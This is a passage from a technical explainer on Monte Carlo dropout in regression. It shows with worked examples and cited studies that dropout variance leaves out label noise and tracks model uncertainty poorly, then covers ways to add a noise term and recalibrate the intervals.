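The derivative with respect to w is −2a + 2w/q, which is zero at

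w = qa

With this weight, a pass returns ax if the input stays on and 0 if it drops out. The average output is qax, slightly closer to zero than the true mean, and the variance across passes is

dropout variance = q(1 − q)a²x²

The noise variance does not appear in this formula. Take q = 0.9, a = 2 and x = 1. The true mean is 2. In the long run, 90% of passes return 2 and 10% return 0, so the prediction is 1.8 and the dropout standard deviation is √0.36 = 0.6. These numbers are the same whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 5.

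The table assumes bell-shaped noise and shows what happens if someone uses the prediction plus or minus 1.96 dropout standard deviations as a 95% interval for new labels. That interval always runs from 0.62 to 2.98.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Dropout standard deviation | Range that contains 95% of new labels | Share of new labels inside the dropout interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.80 to 2.20 | over 99.9% |
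| 1 | 0.6 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.92 to 5.92 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.6 | −7.80 to 11.80 | 19% |

With little noise the interval is about six times too wide, and with a lot of noise it misses four labels out of five. If we add the noise variance of 25 to the dropout variance of 0.36 in the last row, the interval becomes 1.8 ± 9.9 and covers 95% of new labels. Adding the noise variance can't correct the interval in the first row, where the dropout variance is already too large.

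Changing the keep probability does not solve the problem either. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* notes that dropping units more often tends to widen the band. In the linear formula, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.8. But q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5, where the standard deviation is 1, so no keep probability can produce the standard deviation of 5 needed in the noisiest case. The dropout variance also grows with x², while the noise is constant. At x = 0, every pass returns 0, so the interval has zero width.

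Dropping the only input is arguably an unusual design, and Gal's blog post warns against it because the network then returns a function that ignores x. Gal's thesis also solves linear regression with any number of inputs and a prior on the weights. Gal doesn't divide the remaining inputs by q, so with one input and plenty of data the best weight is a instead of qa. The average prediction is still qax, and the dropout variance is the same.

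#### More data does not reduce the dropout variance

The formula also doesn't depend on the number of training examples. Real model uncertainty about the slope a should shrink as the number of examples grows, but with a fixed keep probability, the dropout standard deviation at x = 1 stays at 0.6.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for networks of any design. If the dropout rate and the weight penalty are fixed, duplicating every example in the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call the result "somewhat contrived", and exact copies do indeed contain no new information. But in the linear example, the dropout variance also doesn't shrink when the added examples are new.

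Gal addresses this by tuning the keep probability q along with the weights. At the best weight, the expected loss in the linear example is σ² + (1 − q)a², which is lowest when q = 1. With few examples, another term in Gal's objective moves the best q towards one half, but its influence fades as the dataset grows. Gal proves that for linear regression the best q approaches 1 as data accumulate, so the dropout variance falls to zero, as model uncertainty should when data are unlimited.

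Tuning therefore makes the dropout variance a better measure of model uncertainty but a worse estimate of the total error. In the case with noise of 5, the standard deviation across passes would fall from 0.6 towards 0 as data accumulated, but new labels would still scatter by 5.

### Labels that are nothing but noise

The gap is largest when the inputs contain no information about the label. Suppose that

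y = 5 + noise with a standard deviation of 3

for every input. The conditional mean is 5 everywhere. Most networks end with an output bias, a constant that the network adds to its prediction and that dropout does not switch off. The network can set this bias to 5 and all the weights leading to the output to zero. The prediction is then 5 for every input and under every mask, and the expected squared error is 9, the noise variance. No other setting can do better, and weight decay also favours weights of zero.

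The ideal network therefore has a dropout variance of exactly zero. Every one of a thousand passes would return 5, and a user who took their spread for the error would conclude that the next label will certainly be 5. But if the noise is bell-shaped, 95% of new labels fall between −0.9 and 10.9. Kendall and Gal's version of the variance formula gives the right answer here, because the part that comes from the passes is zero when they all agree, which leaves the noise variance σ².

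The result changes a little if the network has no output bias. Suppose 100 identical units, each with an output of 1 and a keep probability of 0.9, have to produce the constant together. The number of units that stay on varies from pass to pass, so even at the best weights the outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.17. This spread comes from how the network builds its prediction, and it depends on the number of units but not on the size of the data noise.

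### The same result for any network

Most networks have many layers and nonlinear units, but the noise separates from the rest of the loss in the same way. Let g(x, z) be the output at input x under mask z, and let ḡ(x) be its average over all masks. The split of squared error into noise and a second term, applied to the average over masks as well, gives

expected loss at x = σ²(x) + (f(x) − ḡ(x))² + dropout variance at x

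In the linear example with a noise variance of 25, the three terms at x = 1 are 25, 0.04 and 0.36. With the pure-noise labels, they are 9, 0 and 0.

Only the last two terms depend on the weights. With unlimited data, two datasets with the same inputs and the same true function therefore lead to the same best weights, even if one is far noisier. The dropout variance at each input is then the same for both datasets. This also holds when the noise varies with the input, because σ²(x) still does not depend on the weights.

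The formula also shows that the dropout variance is part of the loss. Training therefore reduces the variation in predictions between masks, leaving some only where removing it would make the average prediction worse. The remaining variation depends on the shape of the function, the design of the network and the keep probability. It can still be larger for unfamiliar inputs, where training has not reduced it, but there is no reason to expect it to match the noise in the data.

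When data noise causes most of the error, the dropout variance may not even show which predictions have larger errors. *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology* (2026) used a neural network to infer the motion of gas around galaxies from its appearance. The standard deviation across dropout passes did not correlate significantly with the actual errors, which the paper links to large data noise.

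### How noise leaks in when data are scarce

With a limited number of examples, the noise affects the dropout variance through the fitted weights. In the linear example, training on N examples gives an estimate â of the true slope a, so the dropout standard deviation at x = 1 becomes 0.3 × |â|. If N = 25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the estimated slope has a standard error of 5/√25 = 1 around the true value of 2.

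If the noise happens to push the estimate up to 3, the dropout standard deviation rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the noise pushes it down to 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.3. The noise is equally large in both cases, so the change in dropout variance depends on an accident of the sample. Averaged over many training sets, the dropout variance is

q(1 − q)(a² + σ²/N)x²

which is 0.45 instead of 0.36. Noise with a variance of 25 has added only 0.09. With 2,500 examples it would add less than 0.001.

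More label noise can reduce the dropout variance. In the theory, the weight decay λ is proportional to 1/τ when the length-scale is fixed, so noisier labels lead to stronger weight decay. This shrinks the weights, which makes the outputs less sensitive to the dropout masks. With 100 examples and a length-scale of 1, increasing the noise from 0.1 to 5 lowers the typical estimated slope from 2.0 to 1.6 and the dropout standard deviation from 0.60 to 0.48.

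In exact Bayesian regression with the same prior, the standard deviation for the mean at x = 1 instead rises from 0.01 to 0.45, because noisier labels leave the slope less certain. The dropout value of 0.48 in the noisy case is close to the exact one only by coincidence, since the dropout value in the clean case is about 60 times too large.

Label noise can also affect the dropout variance when a large network overfits. A network that fits noisy labels closely may need large weights, and its outputs may then vary more from mask to mask. But if it has enough units to reproduce a noisy label under nearly every mask, its outputs near that label barely change between passes, and the dropout variance there is small. The same noise can therefore raise or lower the dropout variance, depending on the network and how long it trains.

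A higher dropout variance on a noisier dataset is therefore weak evidence that the method measures noise. Djupskås and colleagues trained on 50 points and found that the dropout variance rose with the noise but did not resemble it, even after they tuned the settings and supplied the noise level to the training loss. To measure the noise, the dropout standard deviation would have to approach the noise standard deviation as data accumulate, but the influence of the noise fades instead.

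### Other methods that sample only the mean

Dropout is one of several ways to obtain a set of plausible functions. Another is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights. If each network predicts only a mean, the variance between their predictions leaves out the noise, as the dropout variance does. With plenty of data, the networks should all come close to the conditional mean, so the variance between their predictions should approach zero however noisy the labels are.

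*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) measured the gap on a dataset for predicting the release year of songs. Five networks trained on squared error gave 80% intervals that contained only 20% of the test observations. If the errors were normally distributed and similar in size across songs, intervals that narrow would mean that the standard deviation between the networks was about a fifth of the typical error, so the variance between them would account for only about 4% of the squared error.

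Noise may not explain all of the rest, because the five networks could share a bias that their disagreement doesn't reveal. Networks that also learned to predict a variance gave well-calibrated intervals on the same data. This supports the view that a noise term was missing, although a learned variance can also compensate for a shared bias.

A common variation, called the bootstrap, is to train each network on a different random resample of the data. Because the networks are trained on different noisy labels, their disagreement reflects the effect of the noise on the estimated mean, which is much smaller than the noise itself. In the earlier example of 100 readings, the averages of the resamples would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, while the noise has a standard deviation of 2. Multiplying by √100 would recover the noise level in that example, but a neural network has no equally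 simple multiplier, because the number of examples that effectively determine a prediction varies from input to input and is usually unknown.

Even a Bayesian network with a much better posterior than dropout's leaves out the noise if its user samples only means. Djupskås and colleagues trained one with a noise term, but typically left this term out of predictions to focus on model uncertainty. When they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the variance of the predictions stayed about the same in the region with training data. That is reasonable for the uncertainty of the mean, but a range for new labels would have needed to be much wider.

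Leaving out the noise is sometimes the right choice. Osband and colleagues argue that a system choosing which actions to try next should use model uncertainty, because repeating an action whose outcome is uncertain only because of noise yields little new information.

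## What dropout variance tracks in experiments

The dropout variance leaves out the noise, and it can also be a poor measure of model uncertainty. A good measure should be larger where training data are scarce and shrink as data accumulate. In experiments, the dropout variance often stays flat where data are missing. There is also little reason to expect it to shrink unless the dropout rate (the chance that a unit switches off, 1 − q) falls as the dataset grows.

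### A gap in the training data

Djupskås and colleagues tested dropout on a curve they knew exactly:

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

The three r values were drawn at random. Inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, but the training data had no points between −0.5 and 0.5. Each dataset had 15, 50 or 150 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The dropout network had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 32 units each, and a dropout rate of 15%.

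They compared it with two Bayesian methods. One was a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that can be updated exactly from data. The other was a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior with a slower but more accurate algorithm.

Both Bayesian methods gave wider 95% intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout interval had roughly the same width everywhere, whatever the number of points. Raising the noise to 0.2 widened the dropout interval about evenly, so it was still no wider in the gap than near the data.

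A two-dimensional test gave the same result. The true surface had ripples inside a circle, and all the training points lay outside it. To get fits of similar quality, Djupskås and colleagues trained the Gaussian process on 500 points and the dropout network on 10,000. The Gaussian process's variance was higher inside the circle than outside. The dropout variance was constant across the surface, although the network's errors inside the circle were large.

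The network's predictions also depended on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Over 100 seeds, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156. The flat variance appeared in all four runs that Djupskås and colleagues compared in detail. Predictions from networks with different seeds differed most where there were no data, so combining them gave an interval that widened in the gap. When the networks were trained without dropout, the interval looked even more like the Bayesian ones, which suggests that the improvement came from using several networks.

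The tests were small and used the same settings for every dataset. The sampled Bayesian network also used a different type of unit from the dropout network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to reject the method. In the abstract of the published version (2026), they say only that dropout's estimates "may not be as reliable" as those of traditional Bayesian methods.

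### Why the variance can stay low between clusters

For networks with one hidden layer, there is a mathematical reason for the missing uncertainty. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs, one pass gives

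output = b + Σ zᵢvᵢhᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, vᵢ is its weight, zᵢ is its mask and b is the output bias. The masks are independent, so their variances add up:

dropout variance = q(1 − q) Σ vᵢ²hᵢ(x)²

Along any straight line through the inputs, a ReLU unit is zero on one side of some point and rises steadily on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upwards. The variance is a sum of such curves, so it is convex, and between two points it can never exceed the larger of its values at those points. If the variance is small at two clusters of data, it is therefore small everywhere between them, whatever the dropout rate, prior or training method.

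The proof does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues show that the dropout variance of these networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous shape, including one with a peak in the gap, but training did not produce such a shape. They compared dropout with exact Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide version of the same network. The dropout standard deviation was often about ten times too small between two clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. Starting from weights that already gave a wide interval in the gap did not help either, because further training removed it.

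This matters when the variance decides which data to collect. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled cases from a dataset on ship engines, then added 50 more, each time choosing the case with the highest variance. With one hidden layer, the dropout network ended with an RMSE of 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random selection. With exact inference, the same strategy reduced the RMSE from 0.12 to 0.04. Dropout did best with three hidden layers, where selecting by variance gave 0.38 and random selection gave 0.43. The dropout network did badly partly because its variance did not fall in clusters that were already heavily sampled.

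### Better results far from the data

Gal had reported more favourable results in the doctoral thesis chapter *Uncertainty Quality*. One test used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, an ordinary network predicted an unreasonable value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted an unreasonable value, but its interval, like that of a Gaussian process, was much wider. In a second test, on solar radiation records with missing sections, the dropout interval widened over the gaps.

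Extrapolation is an easier test for a ReLU network than a gap in the data. Each dropout mask gives a function made of straight pieces, and far from the data that function continues along its last piece. Lines with different slopes move apart, so the variance keeps growing with distance. With tanh units, whose output levels off, Gal found that the variance stayed bounded. Djupskås and colleagues also used ReLU units for dropout, but their inputs ended at 1.3, so the lines had little distance over which to separate.

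Gal's networks were also larger, with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, while Djupskås and colleagues used two layers of 32. Gal's weight decay in the solar test was 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with their 10⁻⁴. A larger network with a weaker penalty has more freedom to vary where no data constrain it. This could explain why Gal's interval widened in the gaps, but confirming it would require changing these settings one at a time.

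The results for gaps also conflict less than they seem to, because Gal mainly asked whether the uncertainty increased, whereas Foong and colleagues asked whether it increased enough. Gal acknowledges that dropout "considerably" underestimated the uncertainty in the solar gaps.

### Duplicating the dataset

According to a lemma by Osband and colleagues, duplicating the data leaves the dropout distribution unchanged if the dropout rate and weight penalty are fixed. The proof starts from the training loss, which is an average over examples and masks, plus the penalty. Duplicating every example doubles both the sum of the losses and the number of examples, so the average stays the same for every setting of the weights, and the same weights minimise the loss. The masks also have the same probabilities, so the outputs have the same distribution. The proof works for any network and any loss, provided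 training reaches the same minimum both times.

Dropout variance is the same whether the training data contain one observation of each case or a thousand identical copies. A Bayesian method that treated the copies as independent observations would report less uncertainty as their number grew.

Foong and colleagues point out that the lemma requires a fixed weight penalty. In the theory behind Monte Carlo dropout, the weight decay is proportional to 1/N when the prior is fixed, so doubling the data should halve the decay.

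But this correction can increase the variance. In the linear example from the previous section, with 100 examples, a noise standard deviation of 5 and a length-scale of 1, the typical dropout standard deviation at x = 1 is 0.48. Duplicating the data and halving the weight decay lets the weight increase, which raises this standard deviation to 0.53. With exact Bayesian regression, duplicating the data would instead lower the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.33.

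### Learning the dropout rate

A better answer to the lemma is to let the dropout rate depend on the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, train the rate of each layer together with the weights. Their loss has three parts: the usual misfit to the labels, a penalty on the weights, and a term that rewards a high entropy of the masks. For a layer with dropout rate p, the entropy per mask is

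H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

As in Gal's linear regression, the entropy term pulls the dropout rate p towards 0.5, where the entropy is highest, but this effect weakens as the amount of data grows.

Training adjusts each parameter in small steps, which does not work directly for p because a mask jumps between 0 and 1. Gal and colleagues replace the jump with a steep but smooth transition. For each unit, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

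d = sigmoid( [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t )

The sigmoid function gives a value d between 0 and 1, and the unit's output is multiplied by 1 − d. With p = 0.2 and t = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a d of almost 0, so the unit stays on, while a draw of 0.9 gives a d of almost 1, so the unit switches off. Because d changes smoothly with p, training can adjust the dropout rate p like any other parameter.

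Gal and colleagues tested the method on the line y = 2x + 8 with a noise standard deviation of 1. The network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and also learned the noise level. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the dropout standard deviation shrank and the learned noise approached 1. The dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, which is still high for a straight line with that much data, possibly because the entropy term has a stronger effect in large networks. In another test, uncertainty fell as a program learning to balance a pendulum gathered data.

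The results on nine standard regression datasets were less clear. Gal and colleagues scored the methods by the average log-likelihood of the test labels, which is higher when a model assigns higher probability density to the observed labels. Concrete Dropout at first scored worse than hand-tuned dropout on eight of the nine datasets. They then fitted the noise precision τ to convergence. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, this raised the score from −2.30 to −0.84 while the RMSE stayed at 0.46, so the whole gain came from a better noise term. After this step, Concrete Dropout scored better than hand-tuned dropout on four datasets and worse on five.

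Osband and colleagues note that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, but with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference. Each layer also uses a single rate for all inputs, so the rate can't be higher only in a gap in the data. The convexity proof holds for any rate, so the uncertainty of a network with one hidden layer still can't be highest between two clusters.

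### The size of the output and the dropout rate

If the amount of data and the noise have little influence on the dropout variance, what determines it? Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for a network with no inputs, in which K identical units produce a constant. If ȳ is the average label, the best weights give

dropout variance = Kq(1 − q)ȳ² / (Kq + 1 − q)²

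The 100 units in the previous section's example without an output bias are a case of this formula. It contains neither the number of examples nor the noise variance. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with 500 units and 3,200 labels that averaged 10:

| Dropout rate | Variance from the formula | Measured, noise of 1 | Measured, noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

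The noise variance differs by a factor of 100 between the last two columns, but the dropout variance rises by only 31% in one row and 16% in the other. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the deviations from the formula to sampling, but with a million passes, sampling error in the variance should be tiny. A more likely cause is that training on noisy labels left the weights slightly unequal.

Because of the factor ȳ², this network's dropout standard deviation would be 28 times larger if it predicted a temperature of 10 °C in kelvins (283 K), although a difference of one degree is the same on both scales. An output bias removes the problem when the network predicts a constant, as in the earlier pure-noise example. Verdoja and Kyrki confirmed this with a larger nonlinear network.

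Without the bias, the larger network's dropout variance increased with the size of the predicted value, even when the labels had no noise. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest keeping dropout away from the last layer when the outputs vary widely.

The dropout rate also has a large effect on the variance. In the table, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly quadruples the variance in the formula. Luna, Luna and Figueiredo, in *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, measured this effect using a dataset of California house prices. They trained one network at a rate of 0.5, then made predictions at rates from 0.1 to 0.9 without retraining it.

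For one case with a true value of $178,000, the dropout standard deviation rose from about $9,600 at a dropout rate of 0.1 to $33,000 at 0.5 and $120,000 at 0.8. In the four cases that Luna and colleagues examined closely, none of the true values fell inside its 95% interval at a rate of 0.1, two did at 0.5, and all four did at 0.7 and 0.8. But at 0.8, three of the four intervals included negative prices.

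As in the linear example, raising the dropout rate is a poor substitute for adding the noise. It also makes the predictions worse. Luna and colleagues found the lowest RMSE at rates between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the rate the weights were trained with.

Retraining the network at each dropout rate can reduce the rate's effect on the variance. In Gal's carbon dioxide test with tanh units, networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty after training. Verdoja and Kyrki also retrained, but their measured variance still rose more than threefold between rates of 0.2 and 0.5.

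Practitioners often choose the dropout rate that gives the most accurate predictions. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) uses a rate of 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy in a search over several settings. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 10% worked best on one set of images but badly on a much larger set. Both examples concern classification, but in regression too, accuracy depends on the average prediction, so the most accurate rate may not give a variance of the right size.

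### Errors far larger than the dropout variation

The network in *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology* predicted the velocity of gas around galaxies for each pixel of a simulated image. Even when the images had no added noise, the typical error was 0.3 to 0.5 times the virial velocity, a reference speed that depends on the galaxy's mass. This was far larger than the dropout standard deviation at every level of brightness. Brighter pixels had smaller errors but a larger dropout standard deviation.

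The paper attributes the large errors to missing information. An image taken from one direction in one colour of light does not determine how the gas is moving, because clouds with different velocities can look alike. For this network, that variation in velocity is data noise, and extra inputs such as the galaxy's mass might reduce it. The paper suggests that the dropout variation is larger for bright pixels because they are rarer in the training data.

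The explanation is plausible, but the difference between the error and the dropout variation doesn't prove it. The network was trained on only 126 galaxies, so it may have large errors that all the masks share, and dropout would miss those too. Training on more galaxies would help separate the two causes, since it could reduce shared errors but not the noise from missing inputs. Comparing several separately trained networks would also help, but by the paper's estimate this would have taken about 100 times more computation than dropout.

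### Is Monte Carlo dropout Bayesian?

Some researchers think these failures come from the way dropout represents the posterior. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a curve made of ten fixed building blocks, each with its own weight, and had to assume that the noise level was known. Switching the ten weights on and off gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves. None of them was the true curve, so the dropout distribution gave it a probability of zero.

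Any finite set of functions, whether the 1,024 dropout curves or an ensemble of five networks, almost certainly misses the exact truth, but its mean and variance can still be useful. The stronger objection to dropout is that its curves all come from one trained set of weights, so the spread between them depends on the size of those weights and the dropout rate, not on how many other curves would fit the data equally well.

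Le Folgoc and colleagues propose another interpretation, in which dropout changes the model instead of approximating its posterior. Each weight gets a random switch with a prior probability of being on. A full Bayesian analysis would use the data to update both the weights and the switches. Monte Carlo dropout fits a single value for each weight but keeps drawing the switches from the prior, so the data never change the switch probabilities. Concrete Dropout learns these probabilities, but only one per layer.

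## Adding one noise value for the whole dataset

The simplest way to include the noise is to add the same constant to every dropout variance. Constant noise is still a common assumption. For example, *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling* (2026), which predicts the remaining life of rolling bearings, fixes the noise variance and trains on squared error with weight decay.

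The hard part is finding the noise value. Repeated measurements give it directly, but without them it has to come from the training settings or the network's errors.

### Reading the noise off the weight decay

Gal and Ghahramani point out that the formula for the weight decay can be solved for the precision:

τ = q l² / (2Nλ)

With a keep probability q of 0.9, a length-scale l of 1, N = 1,000 training examples and a weight decay λ of 0.0001, the precision is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√4.5 = 0.47. Reducing the length-scale to 0.1 lowers the precision to 0.045 and raises the standard deviation to 4.7. The trained network is the same in both cases, and the formula does not use the labels.

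The identity is sound if you choose a length-scale and a noise level first, then compute the weight decay from them. Most people instead tune the weight decay for accuracy, which makes the implied noise arbitrary. *Wasserstein Dropout* (2020) tried weight decays of zero and from 0.000001 to 0.01, and found 0.000001 best overall on a group of small regression problems. In the example with l = 1, the nonzero range corresponds to noise levels from 0.047 to 4.7, and a weight decay of zero implies no noise.

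The implied noise also depends on the size of the dataset. If the dataset grows from 1,000 to 4,000 examples while the weight decay and length-scale stay fixed, the implied standard deviation doubles, even though the labels are no noisier. *Active Learning in CNNs via Expected Improvement Maximization* (2020) avoids this by making the weight decay proportional to 1/N. It sets the noise variance by hand to between 10% and 20% of the average dropout variance. Adding this variance raises the typical standard deviation by less than 10%, however noisy the labels are. Setting the noise this way may do little harm when choosing which cases to label next, but it can't give a reliable range for a new label.

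A factor of two also causes confusion. The identity holds when the training loss is half the mean squared error, as Gal and Ghahramani define it in their appendix. Many programs minimise the full mean squared error, so the correct identity becomes τ = q l² / (Nλ). In the first example, this gives a precision of 9 and noise of 0.33 instead of 0.47. Some programs also halve the weight penalty, so users need to check both parts of the loss.

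### Choosing the precision by validation likelihood

A better way is to try several values of τ and keep the one that makes held-out labels most probable. For one label y and T dropout passes with outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T, the score is

log-likelihood = log [ (1/T) Σ N(y; ŷₜ, 1/τ) ]

where N(y; ŷₜ, 1/τ) is the height at y of a bell curve centred on ŷₜ with variance 1/τ. If the passes all agree, the average score is

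½ log τ − ½ log 2π − ½ τ × (mean squared error)

which is highest when 1/τ equals the mean squared error. Suppose the typical error is 2. A noise standard deviation of 2 then scores −2.11. A value four times too large scores −3.03 and a value four times too small scores −8.23, so the likelihood punishes overconfidence more heavily.

Gal and Ghahramani chose τ this way on ten standard datasets, ranging from 308 to 515,345 cases. Their networks had one hidden layer, usually of 50 units, and dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005. They set the length-scale to 0.01 for most datasets and used the identity only to turn τ into a weight decay. Dropout had a better average test likelihood than two specialised Bayesian methods on all ten datasets.

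The published scores measure dropout together with a tuned noise value, so we can learn little from them about the dropout variance alone. Without the noise term, each bell curve shrinks to a spike, and any label that doesn't exactly match the prediction from one of the passes gets a score of minus infinity.

A bell curve centred on each prediction, with the same width every time, would score about as well. If its standard deviation equals the RMSE, its average score is −1.42 − log(RMSE). The table compares this with the reported scores on eight of the ten datasets. The other two are left out because their published RMSEs have too few digits for a useful comparison.

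| Dataset | RMSE with dropout | Reported log-likelihood | Score of one bell curve with that RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 2.97 | −2.46 | −2.51 |
| Concrete strength | 5.23 | −3.04 | −3.07 |
| Energy use of buildings | 1.66 | −1.99 | −1.93 |
| Power plant output | 4.02 | −2.80 | −2.81 |
| Protein structure | 4.36 | −2.89 | −2.89 |
| Red wine quality | 0.62 | −0.93 | −0.94 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.11 | −1.55 | −1.52 |
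| Song release year | 8.849 | −3.59 | −3.60 |

The comparison is rough, because the width comes from the test errors themselves and differences between the random splits of the data are ignored. Still, no score differs by more than about 0.06. The dropout variance may have been a sizeable part of the total, but the scores would be much the same if it had been close to zero.

Gal and Ghahramani also ran the Boston experiment with dropout switched off, which makes the dropout variance zero. The log-likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59, close to the −2.57 of the better of the two specialised methods. The rise in RMSE from 2.97 to 3.07 accounts for about 0.03 of the drop. The rest of the drop may mean that dropout variance was larger for houses that were harder to predict, though the standard error of the dropout score is 0.06.

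The best τ depends on how well the network has trained. When Gal and Ghahramani trained ten times longer on the energy data but kept the same τ, the RMSE fell from 1.66 to 1.09 and the log-likelihood rose to −1.72. A bell curve matched to the smaller error would have scored about −1.51, so the old noise value was now too large. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained to convergence and chose τ and the dropout rate together on validation data. This cut the RMSE to 0.54 and raised the log-likelihood to −1.21. They also fixed a flaw in the original tuning, which had tested on some of the points used to choose the settings.

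#### A good likelihood with the wrong split

Even a real improvement in likelihood doesn't show that the model uncertainty is right, since an error in the model uncertainty can offset an error in the noise. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, generated 100 points around a straight line, with noise that grew with the input. Their model assumed a constant noise variance of 1, which was too low everywhere. When they deliberately exaggerated the uncertainty about the line, the test likelihood rose, because the wider predictions covered more of the noisy labels. The correct 95% interval for the slope under their model ran from 0.63 to 1.07, while the version with the best likelihood gave −0.29 to 1.99. Because the wider interval includes zero, a user who trusted the likelihood would have concluded that the input might have no effect.

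### Noise from held-out errors

The network's errors give a more direct estimate of the noise, but its errors on the training data are too small. In a linear regression with k weights and N examples, the average squared error is σ²(1 − k/N) on the training labels and σ²(1 + k/N) on new labels at the same inputs. With 20 weights, 100 examples and a noise variance of 25, the training error is 20 and the error on new labels is 30. A large network can fit its training labels far more closely than this regression does.

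Zhu and Laptev (2017) objected to the weight-decay identity because it makes the noise depend on an assumption about smoothness. In *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, they instead estimated the noise variance as the mean squared error on a separate validation set. This estimate is too high on average, because held-out errors also include the error of the estimated mean. Model uncertainty is supposed to measure that error, so adding the dropout variance can count it twice. Suppose the noise variance is 9 and the squared error of the estimated mean averages 4. The held-out figure is 13, which is already the correct total. If the dropout variance is also 4, the sum is 17, and a nominal 95% interval covers about 97.5% of new labels.

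Subtracting the average dropout variance from the held-out figure solves this. Here 13 − 4 gives the true noise variance of 9. If the dropout variance were only 0.5, the subtraction would give 12.5, which is too high for the noise, but the average total variance would still be 13. *Short-term Load Forecasting with Deep Residual Networks* (2018) instead includes an adjustable factor in the noise estimate and picks the value that gives the best 90% and 95% intervals on the validation data.

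Zhu and Laptev argue that the double counting shrinks as the training set grows, because the estimated mean approaches the true one. This holds only if the network has no systematic bias. A bias that more data can't remove stays in the held-out error and is counted as noise. That is useful for setting the width of an interval, because a correct noise value alone would leave the bias out. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, tested a dropout network on an artificial curve with few training points in the middle and gave it the true noise level. Its 95% intervals covered only 60% of the test labels, because the errors in the mean were much larger than the noise.

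#### Uber's trip forecasts

Zhu and Laptev tested their method on daily Uber trip counts in eight cities. They used one network for all the cities. Its encoder summarised the previous 28 days, and a second part made the forecast. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over eight months.

| What the interval includes | Average coverage | Lowest city | Highest city |
|---|---|---|---|
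| Dropout in the forecasting part only | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in both parts | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
| Dropout in both parts, plus noise | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

The noise term brought average coverage almost exactly to 95%, but the intervals were too narrow for Chicago and too wide for Boston. If the days were independent, each city's coverage would have a standard error of only about 1.4 percentage points, so these differences are probably real. The network used logarithms of the trip counts, so a constant noise value corresponds to a constant percentage. Without that step, one value would probably have suited large and small cities even less well.

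### Multiplying by one factor

Another repair multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same number s. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, compute it from m validation cases:

s = √[ (1/m) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / vᵢ ]

Here vᵢ is the model's variance for case i. If the model's standard deviations for three cases are 1, 1 and 2 and the errors are 2, 1 and 6, the ratios of squared error to variance are 4, 1 and 9. Their average is 4.67, and s is its square root, 2.16. This value maximises the likelihood of the validation labels if the errors are normally distributed, and it leaves the predictions unchanged.

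Laves and colleagues tried three kinds of network on each of four medical tasks, such as estimating a child's age from images of the hand. The factor s ranged from 1.26 to 3.98, so the predicted errors were too small for all twelve networks. One network's 90% intervals for age contained only about 50% of the true values before scaling, and scaling improved them considerably.

They also grouped the test cases by predicted variance and measured the gap between that variance and the actual squared error in each group. Scaling reduced the average gap for nine of the twelve networks, left it the same for two and increased it for one. A small recalibration network, which could change the variances more flexibly, did worse on the smallest dataset, probably because it overfitted the 600 validation images.

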